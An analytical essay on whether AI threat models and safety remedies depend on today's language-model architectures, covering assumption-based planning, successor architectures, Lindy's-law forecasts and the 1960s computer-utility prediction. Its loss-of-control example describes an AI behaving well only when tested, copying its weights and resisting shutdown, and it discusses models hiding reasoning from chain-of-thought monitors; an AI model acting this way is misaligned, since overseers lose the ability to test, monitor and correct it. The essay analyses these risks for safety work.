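# Do AI threat models assume that today's architectures will last?

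## What it means for a threat model to depend on an architecture

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. Researchers wrote most of today's threat models, and most proposals for preventing the harms in them, while large language models (LLMs) dominated the field. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict human text and then adjust by further training. Nobody knows how long LLMs will stay dominant, and people who work on AI risk disagree about how much of their work depends on them.

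In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes complains that most of the field takes LLMs for granted without quite admitting it. He guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially everything. When asked directly, many of them agree that methods might change before then. But if they are asked anything else about the future, Byrnes writes, "they'll answer as if they expect no such change."

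The 95 percent figure is one observer's impression, not a survey result. Byrnes also has a stake, because he expects a very different kind of AI to arrive suddenly and overtake LLMs. But his complaint does not depend on that forecast. Someone who believes that LLMs will reach superintelligence still has reason to know which conclusions would fail if they did not. An answer that leaves out new methods also does not always rest on a hidden assumption, since the reasons behind it may apply to any method. Finding out requires examining each step of the argument.

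### How developers make and run a current model

An LLM consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs improve. Most leading models share a layout called the transformer, which helps the network pick out the parts of an input that matter most for interpreting the rest. The transformer is an example of an architecture, which is the structure of an AI system, including its parts, how they process information and how developers train them. A paradigm is broader and covers all the methods and machines that a field uses by default. Replacing the transformer with another network that learned from the same text on the same chips would change the architecture but not the paradigm. Byrnes has a change of paradigm in mind.

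The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual process, which begins with pretraining. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which for LLMs are mostly text from across the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. At the start of 2026, the computing for one leading training run cost about $500 million, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion.

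Further training turns this general predictor into a product. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some outputs and penalize others, which makes the rewarded behavior more frequent. The rewards may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

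Then the company releases the model and people use it, a stage known as inference. The weights stay fixed during this stage, so a conversation with a user doesn't change the model. The company may later train an updated version or connect the model to a database of recent facts.

Threat models and remedies lean on several features of this process:

- Training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which are scarce.
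- Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so the size of a training run serves as a rough sign of danger.
- A model's behavior comes first from human text and then from reinforcement learning.
- Progress has needed heavy spending, which few organizations can afford.
- The weights do not change between one release and the next.
- Much of the model's reasoning appears as text that people can read.

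### Changes in chips, in learning and in deployment

Talk of AI "changing" can conflate developments that have little to do with one another. For example, a company could switch from pretraining models on graphics processing units (GPUs) to using tensor processing units (TPUs), and still make the same sort of model for the same customers.

A learning method can change without new chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most gains came from larger training runs for about a decade. More recently, developers found further gains by training models to reason at length before answering. This change required no new class of processor, and users still typed into a chat window.

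A developer can change how a model is deployed without changing the model itself. To build an agent, a system that pursues goals with limited human oversight, a developer can take an existing model and add software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The agent may have the same weights as last month's chatbot but differ in what it can access and how often a person checks its work.

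These changes can affect each other. For example, the new way of training reasoning models also raised demand for chips, because these models use more computation per question. It still matters which change is meant. An export rule written around GPUs could fail to cover a new chip that runs ordinary LLMs. A rule about what agents may do without human approval could still apply after several changes in learning methods.

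### A test from military planning

RAND, a US nonprofit research institute, worked on a similar problem for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army's long-range planners had been extrapolating current trends to a most likely future and planning for it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) considered this reasonable in a stable world but risky when no single future was very likely. They proposed starting from the assumptions beneath an existing plan. They called an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan.

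In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan depends on it and "vulnerable" if plausible events could overturn it. The book's running example is a dinner for two. The guest's availability is load-bearing because the plan collapses if the guest does not come. That assumption may also be very vulnerable on a first date, but it is probably solid for a spouse's birthday, even though the plan depends on it just as much.

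A threat model is not a plan, so the test needs some adapting. The adapted test is to state the assumption, suppose it is false, and ask separately whether the harm could still occur and whether the proposed remedy would still work, since the answers can differ.

Calling an assumption vulnerable means that it could fail, not that it will. In 1987 RAND's analysts found that a proposed military doctrine relied on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The drafters changed the doctrine to address this explicitly, and the assumption later became more secure. In late 2000 a manufacturing company's plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method prevents. This report uses the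 method for a more modest purpose, to separate the question of how much depends on today's technology from the question of how long that technology will last.

### The test applied to one threat model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The elements it describes can be combined into a short example. A developer rewards a system for something that only roughly matches the intended goal, and the system develops a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. It detects when it is being tested and behaves acceptably during those tests. After release it gains access to cloud computing, copies its weights to other machines and keeps running when its operators try to shut it down.

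The remedies in the same document include reading the system's chain of thought for signs of trouble, testing it before release, and limiting its access and permissions. Another proposal, which Byrnes discusses, is for governments to monitor large data centers.

| Assumption | If false, could the harm still come about? | If false, what happens to the remedies? |
|---|---|---|
| The system reasons in readable text | Yes, and with less warning | Reading the chain of thought no longer works |
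| The weights stay fixed after release | Yes, and the wrong goal could also develop during use | Tests before release reveal less about later behavior |
| The system needs a large data center | Yes, and copies would have many more places to run | Watching data centers loses most of its value |
| Training produces a system that pursues goals | Much less easily, unless a person directs the system to escape control | Limits on access remain useful against misuse |

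In the first three rows, a change of architecture would weaken a remedy but leave the harm in place. An argument that something else will replace LLMs may therefore be a reason to doubt a safety plan, but not a reason to worry less about the danger. In the last row, the harm itself depends on the architecture because it requires a system that pursues goals. Even so, a person could still cause that harm by building or instructing a system to undermine human control.

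Limits on access depend less on architecture than the other remedies do. A system can be denied permission to open cloud accounts whatever kind of network it contains. But these limits would lose some force if a copy of the system could run on a home computer, and Byrnes thinks it could. Byrnes guesses that, in a future paradigm, training a human-level system from scratch will take something like one consumer gaming GPU. In that case tens of thousands of actors could do it, and a government that knew the location of every giant data center, and the code running there, would be only marginally better off. *Foom & Doom 1* does not defend the figure, but refers readers to an earlier piece. The example therefore shows how much depends on the assumption that such systems need giant data centers, but judging whether that assumption is likely to fail would take separate evidence.

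The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes learning continuously from users as an emerging area of development, so the assumption of fixed weights is vulnerable as well as load-bearing. Dewar's method then calls for a signpost, an event that would show the assumption failing, such as a leading developer releasing a model that rewrites its own weights in use. It also calls for shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. A rule against such updating in critical infrastructure would be a shaping action, and building tests that keep running after release would be a hedging action.

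### What prominent documents state openly

Some assumptions do no harm because everyone can see them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures that British officials use to test policies, leaves out any action by the UK government. The office explains that this lets officials add their own policy and see how it fares.

Readers get no such chance with an unstated assumption, even though it may once have been stated. Dewar describes organizations that carry out a successful plan and forget what made it work. The original assumptions become part of standard procedure and culture, and eventually nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them.

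Byrnes's complaint falls somewhere between these cases, since it is about people who acknowledge a possibility and then ignore it in their reasoning. A sentence conceding that methods may change is therefore weak evidence against his complaint. The test is whether the concession changes the threats and remedies that follow.

By that standard, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does fairly well in places. It notes that researchers may discover new approaches that sidestep current bottlenecks. It also advises regulators to prepare for rapid changes in the resources that AI development requires, since by 2030 developers might reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computation. Its four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, make less allowance for new approaches. In them, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and new methods appear mainly as a reason for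 faster progress. Even the fastest scenario relies on exponential gains "within existing paradigms", plus algorithmic breakthroughs. Yet the report compares this scenario to DNA sequencing, which improved so quickly because new sequencing paradigms replaced old ones. The passage on remedies for loss of control recommends monitoring the chain of thought without adding that this works only while models reason in text.

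The Government Office for Science likewise sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated toward 2030. Both documents can be defended on the grounds that they look only a few years ahead. Dewar and colleagues insist that planners set a time horizon before judging whether an assumption is vulnerable, and a paradigm that might well be gone by 2040 could still be safe to assume for 2030. That defense is weaker when readers apply the conclusions beyond the period the documents cover.

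Specialists in risk modeling have begun to ask for something close to RAND's method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and proposes a running record of the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, with the evidence for each assumption and the confidence it deserves. It also proposes revising a model when a core assumption fails, not only on a schedule. Its examples concern how often attackers try something, how much skill each step takes, how well defenses work and how much AI helps, but not how developers build the AI. This is partly because the paper deals mostly with misuse, and the kind of network that assisted a cyberattack matters little to the victim. The paper mentions architectures once as a source of risk, noting that improvements in them can suddenly shift the odds of harm.

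*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 as its best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI, is a less clear case of assuming that today's architectures will last, because its plot includes a change of method. Co-author Scott Alexander explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that, in the branch where the AIs turn out to have the wrong goals, they stop reasoning in English and use "neuralese", passing each other strings of internal numbers that people cannot read. This changes more than their speed, since it removes one of the main ways of noticing that something is wrong. Much of the remaining setting stays familiar. The leading companies keep their lead, and openly available models are well behind when the best systems pass human level. Byrnes estimates that the scenario's climb to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research. The writers repeatedly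 asked themselves "what would happen next", a method better suited to changes that develop from existing technology than to changes that come from elsewhere.

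## What could replace today's language models, and how soon

Some possible successors to today's LLMs are changes a company could make to its next model. Others would require starting over with different data and a different way of learning. The table lists seven candidates and the features from the earlier list that each would change.

| Candidate | Departure from a standard LLM | Features it would change |
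|---|---|---|
| State-space and hybrid models | Keep a running summary of earlier text | None |
| Diffusion language models | Fill in many words at once | None for certain, though training would take more chips |
| Latent reasoning | Works through intermediate steps as numbers | Readable reasoning |
| Continual learning | Adjusts the weights during use | Fixed weights, and training size as a sign of danger |
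| World models | Learn from video how situations unfold | Human text as the first source of behavior, and readable reasoning |
| Agents that learn from experience | Learn mainly by acting and seeing the results | Human text as the first source of behavior, and fixed weights |
| Brain-like designs | Imitate the brain's methods of learning | Possibly all six |

### Changes that keep the language model

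A standard LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the terms p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). A transformer chooses each token using attention, which compares the current token with every earlier one. Reading a document twice as long therefore takes about four times as many comparisons, and the model must store a record of every token it has read.

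State-space models replace that growing record with a summary of fixed size. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the rule that one such design, Mamba-2, uses to update its summary H at each token:

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + b_t u_tᵀ

Here u_t carries the content of the new token, b_t determines where in the summary to write it, and a_t determines how much of the old summary to keep. If a_t stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would fall to about 12 percent of its original strength after 20 more tokens. The model can keep a_t close to 1 to preserve important information, but unlike a transformer, it can't look up an exact earlier word.

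Developers therefore combine the two methods in hybrid models. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba classified 58 model releases and found no hybrids from 2022 or 2023, 9 out of 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 out of 27 from 2026. These figures overstate the move away from ordinary attention, because they count models that only mix different kinds of attention as hybrids. Their comparison of 11 high-performing open-weight models in September 2026 is a better guide. Open-weight means that anyone can download the model's weights. Five of the models use linear attention, a close relative of the state-space model, to keep running summaries in most of their layers. All 11 also have some way of looking up individual tokens.

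Some of the best open models already use a different architecture, and they still have every feature on the list. They are trained on human text using large numbers of chips, and they write out their reasoning.

Diffusion language models predict many tokens at once instead of writing them one at a time. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says that when a model writes one token at a time, the wait grows with the length of the answer and the model cannot easily revisit earlier words. To train a diffusion model, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and have the network fill the gaps. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and repeats the process on the remaining blanks. Most large diffusion models generate text in blocks of 4 to 32 tokens.

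Open-weight diffusion models produce text about 2.5 times as fast as standard LLMs of similar accuracy, and commercial developers report speeds up to ten times as fast. But an influential study found that diffusion models need 16 times as much training compute as standard LLMs to reach the same quality of prediction. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked this figure by training about 1,700 models. The older scoring method gave a similar multiple, 17.8, but it scored the models as if they filled in blanks in random order, which they never do in practice. Scoring the same models in the order they do use lowered the multiple to 12.8. Training in blocks with a network design that needs less compute reduced it to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of 4.

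The lowest figure comes from a model with smaller blocks, which writes fewer tokens at once and so loses some of its speed advantage. The training runs in these experiments were also roughly a million times smaller than those of the leading companies. If the multiples hold at larger scale, a switch to diffusion would strengthen the assumption that training needs many chips.

Latent reasoning would affect oversight more directly. A model that reasons in text has to turn its internal state into a word at every step, which discards information. Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues developed, feeds the internal state back in as the next input. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that on elementary math problems Coconut used about a third as many tokens as its competitor but got 34 percent right, compared with the competitor's 43 percent. Hao suspected that the model would have done better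 if the team had trained it this way from the start instead of adapting a standard model.

Later designs build latent reasoning in from the start. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models that learn it during pretraining. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about LLM design, explains that these models pass each token through the same layers several times. One Ouro model runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps, but stores the weights of only 48. Looping saves memory but not computation, and the benefit of extra passes can shrink quickly. Another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, uses two passes because its developers found that a third added little.

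OpenAI may already use looping in GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. The technology news outlet The Information reported this two days before the release. OpenAI has not confirmed it, but Raschka considers it highly likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth of computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which could mean either a small number of loops or more ordinary layers. Astra still writes out a chain of thought, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was harder to monitor in some tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

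It is unclear whether companies will go much further. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists six arguments for this shift and seven against it. One argument for it is that companies increasingly rely on training after pretraining, so imitating human writing matters less. One argument against it is that reasoning in ordinary language may work so well that a model would need much more training before anything else worked better.

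### Systems that would learn differently

An LLM's weights stay fixed after release, so anything it learns later has to fit in its context window or in notes it can reread. Continual learning would let the weights change during use, but new training tends to overwrite old skills, and a deployed system usually isn't given correct answers to learn from.

A model cannot get around the second problem just by training on its own writing. If it samples a huge amount of text from its own probabilities and trains on all of it, on average nothing changes, because its probabilities already match that text. If it favors its most likely words when it writes, repeated training makes it more confident without making it more correct. Useful learning needs some outside check, such as a program that runs or an experiment that works. For now, companies get some of the same benefit by releasing new models often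 and giving agents files of notes.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They want systems to learn mainly from experience, through a continuous stream of actions and consequences lasting months or years. The rewards would come from the world instead of from a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

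Leading companies have already moved part of the way toward Silver and Sutton's proposal. According to Raschka, OpenAI reportedly bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for its models to practice on. In this training, the model receives a task and a screenshot, then chooses a mouse movement or key press. It sees the new screen and continues until it succeeds or fails, and the result serves as feedback. Unlike in Silver and Sutton's proposal, the model starts with human text and stops learning at release. Companies could remove these differences gradually, so the LLM paradigm may have no clear end date.

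Yann LeCun's approach, which relies on world models, would be a sharper break from today's LLMs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years. He left in late 2025 and raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that is building world models.

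A world model predicts how a situation will develop. It could learn from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but much of that detail, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun was still arguing against pixel prediction in a September 2026 lecture covered in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each scene into a compact description and learns to predict the later description from the earlier one. To plan, a system could predict the results of several sequences of actions and choose the one that comes closest to its goal. Designers have to prevent the network from giving every scene the same description, which would make prediction trivially easy.

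World models have not yet caught up with LLMs as general-purpose systems. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models are still brittle.

Brain-like AI is the least developed of the seven, a research program with no working system to test. Byrnes expects someone to reverse engineer or reinvent how the brain learns. In his view, LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning combined with planning, and keep updating what they know. A brain-like system would share features with the world models and experience-based agents described above. It could also overturn the assumption about chips, if Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU could train it.

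### The Lindy calculation

People who are skeptical of AI risk sometimes argue that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. They say AGI would need a new paradigm, so it must be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but disputes that it must therefore be far off. He relies on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a precise version in 1993.

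Suppose a paradigm is a years old and will last T years in total. If today is a random moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The paradigm will survive t more years only if T is greater than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/T is less than a/(a + t). Since every value of the fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is simply a/(a + t). The chance that the paradigm ends within t years is whatever remains:

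P(ends within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Setting this probability to one half gives t = a, so the paradigm has an even chance of ending before it doubles its present age. Setting it to one quarter gives t = a/3, so the paradigm has a one in four chance of ending within another third of its present age. It also has a 10 percent chance of lasting at least another nine times its present age.

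Alexander dates transformers and LLMs to 2017, so they were nine years old in 2026. The rule therefore gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and an even chance within nine. He dates modern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to 2010. Because it was 16 years old in 2026, the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years and an even chance within 16. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a shift this large should allow a 25 percent chance that it comes in the next three to five years. Many people who believe in LLMs expect AGI about that soon.

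### How far to trust the rule

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's list of landmarks includes several others, and the same formula can be applied to each:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25 percent chance within | Even chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71 percent |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 56 percent |
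| Transformers and LLMs, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36 percent |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24 percent |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8 percent |

Each row concerns an advance of a different size, so the rows are not competing estimates of one event. Using the formula requires first deciding how big a change AGI would need, which is the point in dispute. Alexander reasons that AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. This reasoning rules out the last row and makes the fourth a cautious choice. Someone who thinks AGI needs two separate breakthroughs should expect a longer wait than the estimate in any single row.

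It is also hard to say when a paradigm has ended. Alexander uses the word more loosely than this report does and counts the transformer as a paradigm. Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models that Tan and colleagues examined, has three linear-attention layers for every layer of ordinary attention. Under a strict definition of the transformer, its dominance may already be over, yet Kimi K3 is plainly an LLM. Even a long series of such changes would never count as a new paradigm if the definition were looser.

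The formula also assumes that today is a random moment in a technology's life. People are most likely to ask how long a technology will last when it is booming or in trouble, and neither is a typical time. Another problem is that the formula considers only age. It would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, because it ignores what everyone knows about human lifespans. Nobody knows the lifespan of AI paradigms nearly as well, so the rule is more defensible here. Still, evidence that LLMs were running out of room to improve, or that a rival approach was catching up, should count for more than the transformer's age.

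Alexander's own list allows a small check of the rule. In 2010, when deep learning arrived, multi-layer networks were 43 years old by the list's dating, so the rule would have given an even chance that the next comparable advance was at least another 43 years away. The transformer followed only seven years later. The gaps between advances on the list shrink from 43 years to seven, then five, then two. Progress may be speeding up, but people may also remember recent small advances and forget older ones.

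Alexander thinks progress will probably be faster than the rule predicts. Easy discoveries run out, but fields attract more researchers over time, and in practice the two effects roughly cancel. AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems can increasingly help with it. Measuring age in research effort instead of years shows how much this could matter. If effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the chance of replacement reaches 25 percent after about 13 months instead of three years, and 50 percent after less than three years instead of nine. The doubling time is invented, and the calculation assumes that later effort is as productive as earlier effort.

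The calculation also assumes that the effort goes into finding alternatives, but Alexander writes that leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, most of the new researchers are extending the current paradigm. AI itself could either hasten or delay a replacement. An AI system that runs experiments can help a small team test an unusual design, but it is also well suited to making measurable improvements in existing LLMs, where the companies have the most to gain. Alexander therefore seems too confident in calling the Lindy figures a useful upper bound on the wait.

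The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of the delay to the work of scaling up. Because companies now own the necessary computers, a better method found in 2030 could quickly be used in a very large system. This makes sense for a method that already works. But looped transformers go back to a 2018 design, the Universal Transformer, and only now may have reached a leading model. Besides needing enough chips, developers had to find a version worth using. That history suggests that the next paradigm might already be described in an obscure paper, and that nobody will be able to say when it began until years later.

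### Whether language models need a successor

All of this matters less if LLMs can reach AGI by themselves, and results in 2026 favored the view that they can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and says the model helped solve problems that had long been open. Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalization, while a predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. Raschka thinks most of Astra's success probably comes from better training methods and data rather than from looping. If so, the gains came mostly from improving the current paradigm.

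An LLM has helped solve long-open problems, which makes it hard to argue that these models only repeat their training data. More careful critics make narrower claims, and the new evidence affects each claim differently.

LeCun's claim holds up best. He accepts that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well, and mathematics consists of symbols, so a proof is little evidence of whether a model could learn to clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. A stronger objection to LeCun is that dangerous AI may not need that kind of skill, since a system could do a great deal of harm through computers alone.

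The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. According to Raschka, Astra's training relies partly on automatic checks of its answers, and the model can operate ordinary software, so Marcus could count its results as a success for a combined system. But the network itself is still an LLM, so the same results can also be used to argue against him.

Byrnes's argument faces the most direct challenge. Byrnes no longer says that LLMs will plateau, because they could keep improving without becoming more like people, as chess programs do. Byrnes claims instead that LLMs will never match a brain in some abilities. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in that position invented language, science and a global economy. Byrnes thinks the LLMs would fail,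 because each new idea has to build on earlier ones, which the LLMs could keep only as text to reread, not as knowledge in their weights.

Solving a long-open problem usually takes some new ideas, so the mathematical results are some evidence against Byrnes's view. But a model can solve one problem without building on a long chain of its own earlier discoveries, and answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. Byrnes worries that a model learning from its own conclusions would lock in its errors and build on them, and points out that human mathematicians invented their subject without proof checkers. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether LLMs can accumulate knowledge in fields where no program can check the answers, such as running a company or planning a war.

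Byrnes has suggested a more practical test, in which someone spends a year inventing a complicated programming language of an unfamiliar kind, keeps it off the internet, and then compares their skill in it with an AI coding agent's. Byrnes guesses that the person would win. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is some reason to doubt this, but solving a new puzzle takes much less accumulated knowledge than mastering a new language.

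Alexander's second argument would apply even if the critics are right. In the past, when an old paradigm could no longer turn more computing power into better results, a new one allowed progress to continue. If LLMs stall, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying out the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume from where it stopped. Extrapolating from LLMs would therefore give about the right forecast even if something else replaced them.

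How close a successor starts to the level LLMs have reached depends on what it can reuse from them. Hybrid models can reuse almost everything. Tan and colleagues describe several methods for converting a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers and then retraining it briefly, or in one case not at all. Looped models can reuse less, and the Nanbeige team got better results by training from scratch than by converting an existing model. A world model trained on video could be built in the same data centers by many of the same engineers, but it could not simply reuse an LLM's weights. Even the data centers would be of little help to a brain-like system that needs only one GPU, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to start at the level where LLMs stopped.

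Alexander's forecast is also only about capability. Companies could move to latent reasoning or continual learning without interrupting the capability trend. But latent reasoning would prevent the people monitoring a system from reading its reasoning, and continual learning would mean they could no longer rely on tests done before release.

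## The 1960s forecast that computing would become a central utility

The Lindy rule can suggest how long a technology will last, but not which predictions would fail with it. An old forecast is more useful for that because we know how it turned out. In the 1960s, many computer scientists, executives and officials expected people to buy computing the way they bought electricity, from a few very large plants. They had good evidence about the computers of their day. They also attached fears and proposals for regulation to the forecast, and some of these persisted after the forecast failed.

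### Why large computers seemed cheaper

The forecast drew on a rule of thumb that the computer pioneer Herbert Grosch proposed in the late 1940s. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, gives it as a formula:

Computing power = C × (system cost)²

C depends on the technology of the time. A machine that costs four times as much does sixteen times the work, so each calculation costs a quarter as much. Grosch stated the rule in terms of speed in a 1953 paper, quoted in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*, saying that a calculation must be done a hundred times as fast to be done ten times as cheaply.

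A buyer gets this saving only by keeping the large machine busy. Suppose a small computer costs $100,000 a year and does all the work one company needs. Under Grosch's law, a computer costing $400,000 a year could serve sixteen such companies. One company would waste money by buying it alone, but sixteen companies sharing it would pay $25,000 each. Each would save $75,000 a year, minus the cost of sharing.

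Time-sharing made this practical. A time-shared computer gives each user a tiny slice of its time in turn, and it works so much faster than people type that each user seems to have it to themselves. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first demonstrated the technique in November 1961, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*, and the US Defense Department's research agency then gave MIT $3 million a year to develop it. A user with a terminal and a telephone line could work from a different building.

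This led to the idea of a "computer utility", which Robert Fano, who led the MIT project, compared to an electrical distribution system. If the largest plant was always the cheapest, computing might also be a natural monopoly, an industry that one supplier can serve at lower cost than several. Selwyn traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1848 that London could have cheaper gas and water if rival companies stopped duplicating each other's pipes. Governments usually gave one company in such an industry an exclusive franchise and limited its profits.

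### The forecasts

In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article for general readers in The Atlantic, MIT management professor Martin Greenberger (1964) gave two reasons why a regulated monopoly might be the best way to run a computing utility. Nobody can store computation, so a utility would need enough expensive equipment for its busiest hour. It would also need an enormous supervisory program, and several companies writing their own versions would waste effort. He left the question open, because competition encourages imagination and hard work. But he expected that one or two giant firms would probably control even an unregulated industry. He thought that by 2000 the service might be as common as the telephone was in 1964.

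Others expected it sooner. Manley Irwin, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote in 1966 that data centers were expected to "sell computational power to the general public" within a decade. The FCC opened an inquiry that November into whether the growing links between computers and telephone lines required regulation.

General Electric (GE) staked much of its computer business on the idea. It projected that 75 percent of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970, while IBM, the dominant manufacturer, expected time-sharing to make up 30 percent of the market. By 1969 GE's managers believed that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power plant. Estimates of the time-sharing market in 1968 range from $20 million to $70 million, and projections made at the time for about 1973 ran from just over $1 billion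 to $2.5 billion. Even the lowest projection, compared with the highest 1968 estimate, implied fourteenfold growth in five years.

Time-sharing did become a real industry. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) estimates that, after allowing for prices and economic growth, computer shipments grew by about 20 percent a year before commercial time-sharing began in 1965 and by about 11 percent a year from then until 1978. The slowdown is consistent with some customers renting time instead of buying machines, but it could also have come from a maturing market.

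### Telephone lines, minicomputers and microprocessors

The first problem was the cost of connecting customers to the computer. Baran (1967), in *The Coming Computer Utility*, warned that computing was getting cheaper so quickly that communication had become the "overriding cost limitation". A year later, Baran reported that communication accounted for more than half the cost of some planned utilities. Line charges made time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal was over a hundred miles from the computer. Regulations contributed to the problem by preventing separate companies from sharing an expensive line.

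The earlier example shows why cheaper computing hurt the utility. If the price of both machines falls by 90 percent, the small one costs $10,000 a year and a sixteenth of the large one costs $2,500, so sharing saves $7,500 instead of $75,000. If the line to the large machine still costs $10,000 a year, sharing goes from saving $65,000 overall to losing $2,500, even though Grosch's law holds exactly in both cases. Greenberger had noted that computation was getting steadily cheaper while electricity rates stood still, but he counted this in the utility's favor. He also thought the existing telephone network was good enough for a utility.

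Then, between 1968 and 1972, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers, smaller machines that a single department or laboratory could afford. History of Computer Communications remarks that the funding of these companies seemed remote to people watching the mainframe business. In 1970 GE sold nearly all its computer operations to Honeywell. It kept its time-sharing service in the United States and Canada, turning down offers of up to $200 million, even though the service had never made a profit.

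The microprocessor, a general-purpose processor on one chip, moved computing further from the central utility. According to *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021), Intel designed the first one because a Japanese company wanted chips for a calculator, and had it working by 1971. In January 1975 a nearly bankrupt firm in Albuquerque offered a computer kit, the Altair, for under $400. The firm's founder had promised his bank 400 sales and received about 4,000 orders. The Altair had lights and switches but no keyboard or software, and nobody would have considered it for running a company payroll. But in 1977 Apple released a finished computer, and the company's revenue grew from $750,000 that year to $983 million in 1983.

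Economies of scale remained, but they now came from making many small processors instead of one large computer, and a customer could benefit without sharing a machine. Intel listed the Altair's processor at $360 but sold it to the kit's maker for $75 apiece in volume.

### Whether Grosch's law was ever true

The 1960s evidence for Grosch's law was better than the law's later reputation suggests. Kenneth Knight compared computers introduced in the same year and, according to Selwyn, found that computing power rose with cost raised to an exponent of 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work. At 3.1, doubling the price buys more than eight times the computing power, compared with four times under Grosch's original rule. Selwyn found that total expenses at 1,039 federal computer installations, including staff and supplies, rose with the machine's rent raised to an exponent of 0.77,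 so an installation paying twice the rent spent only about 70 percent more overall.

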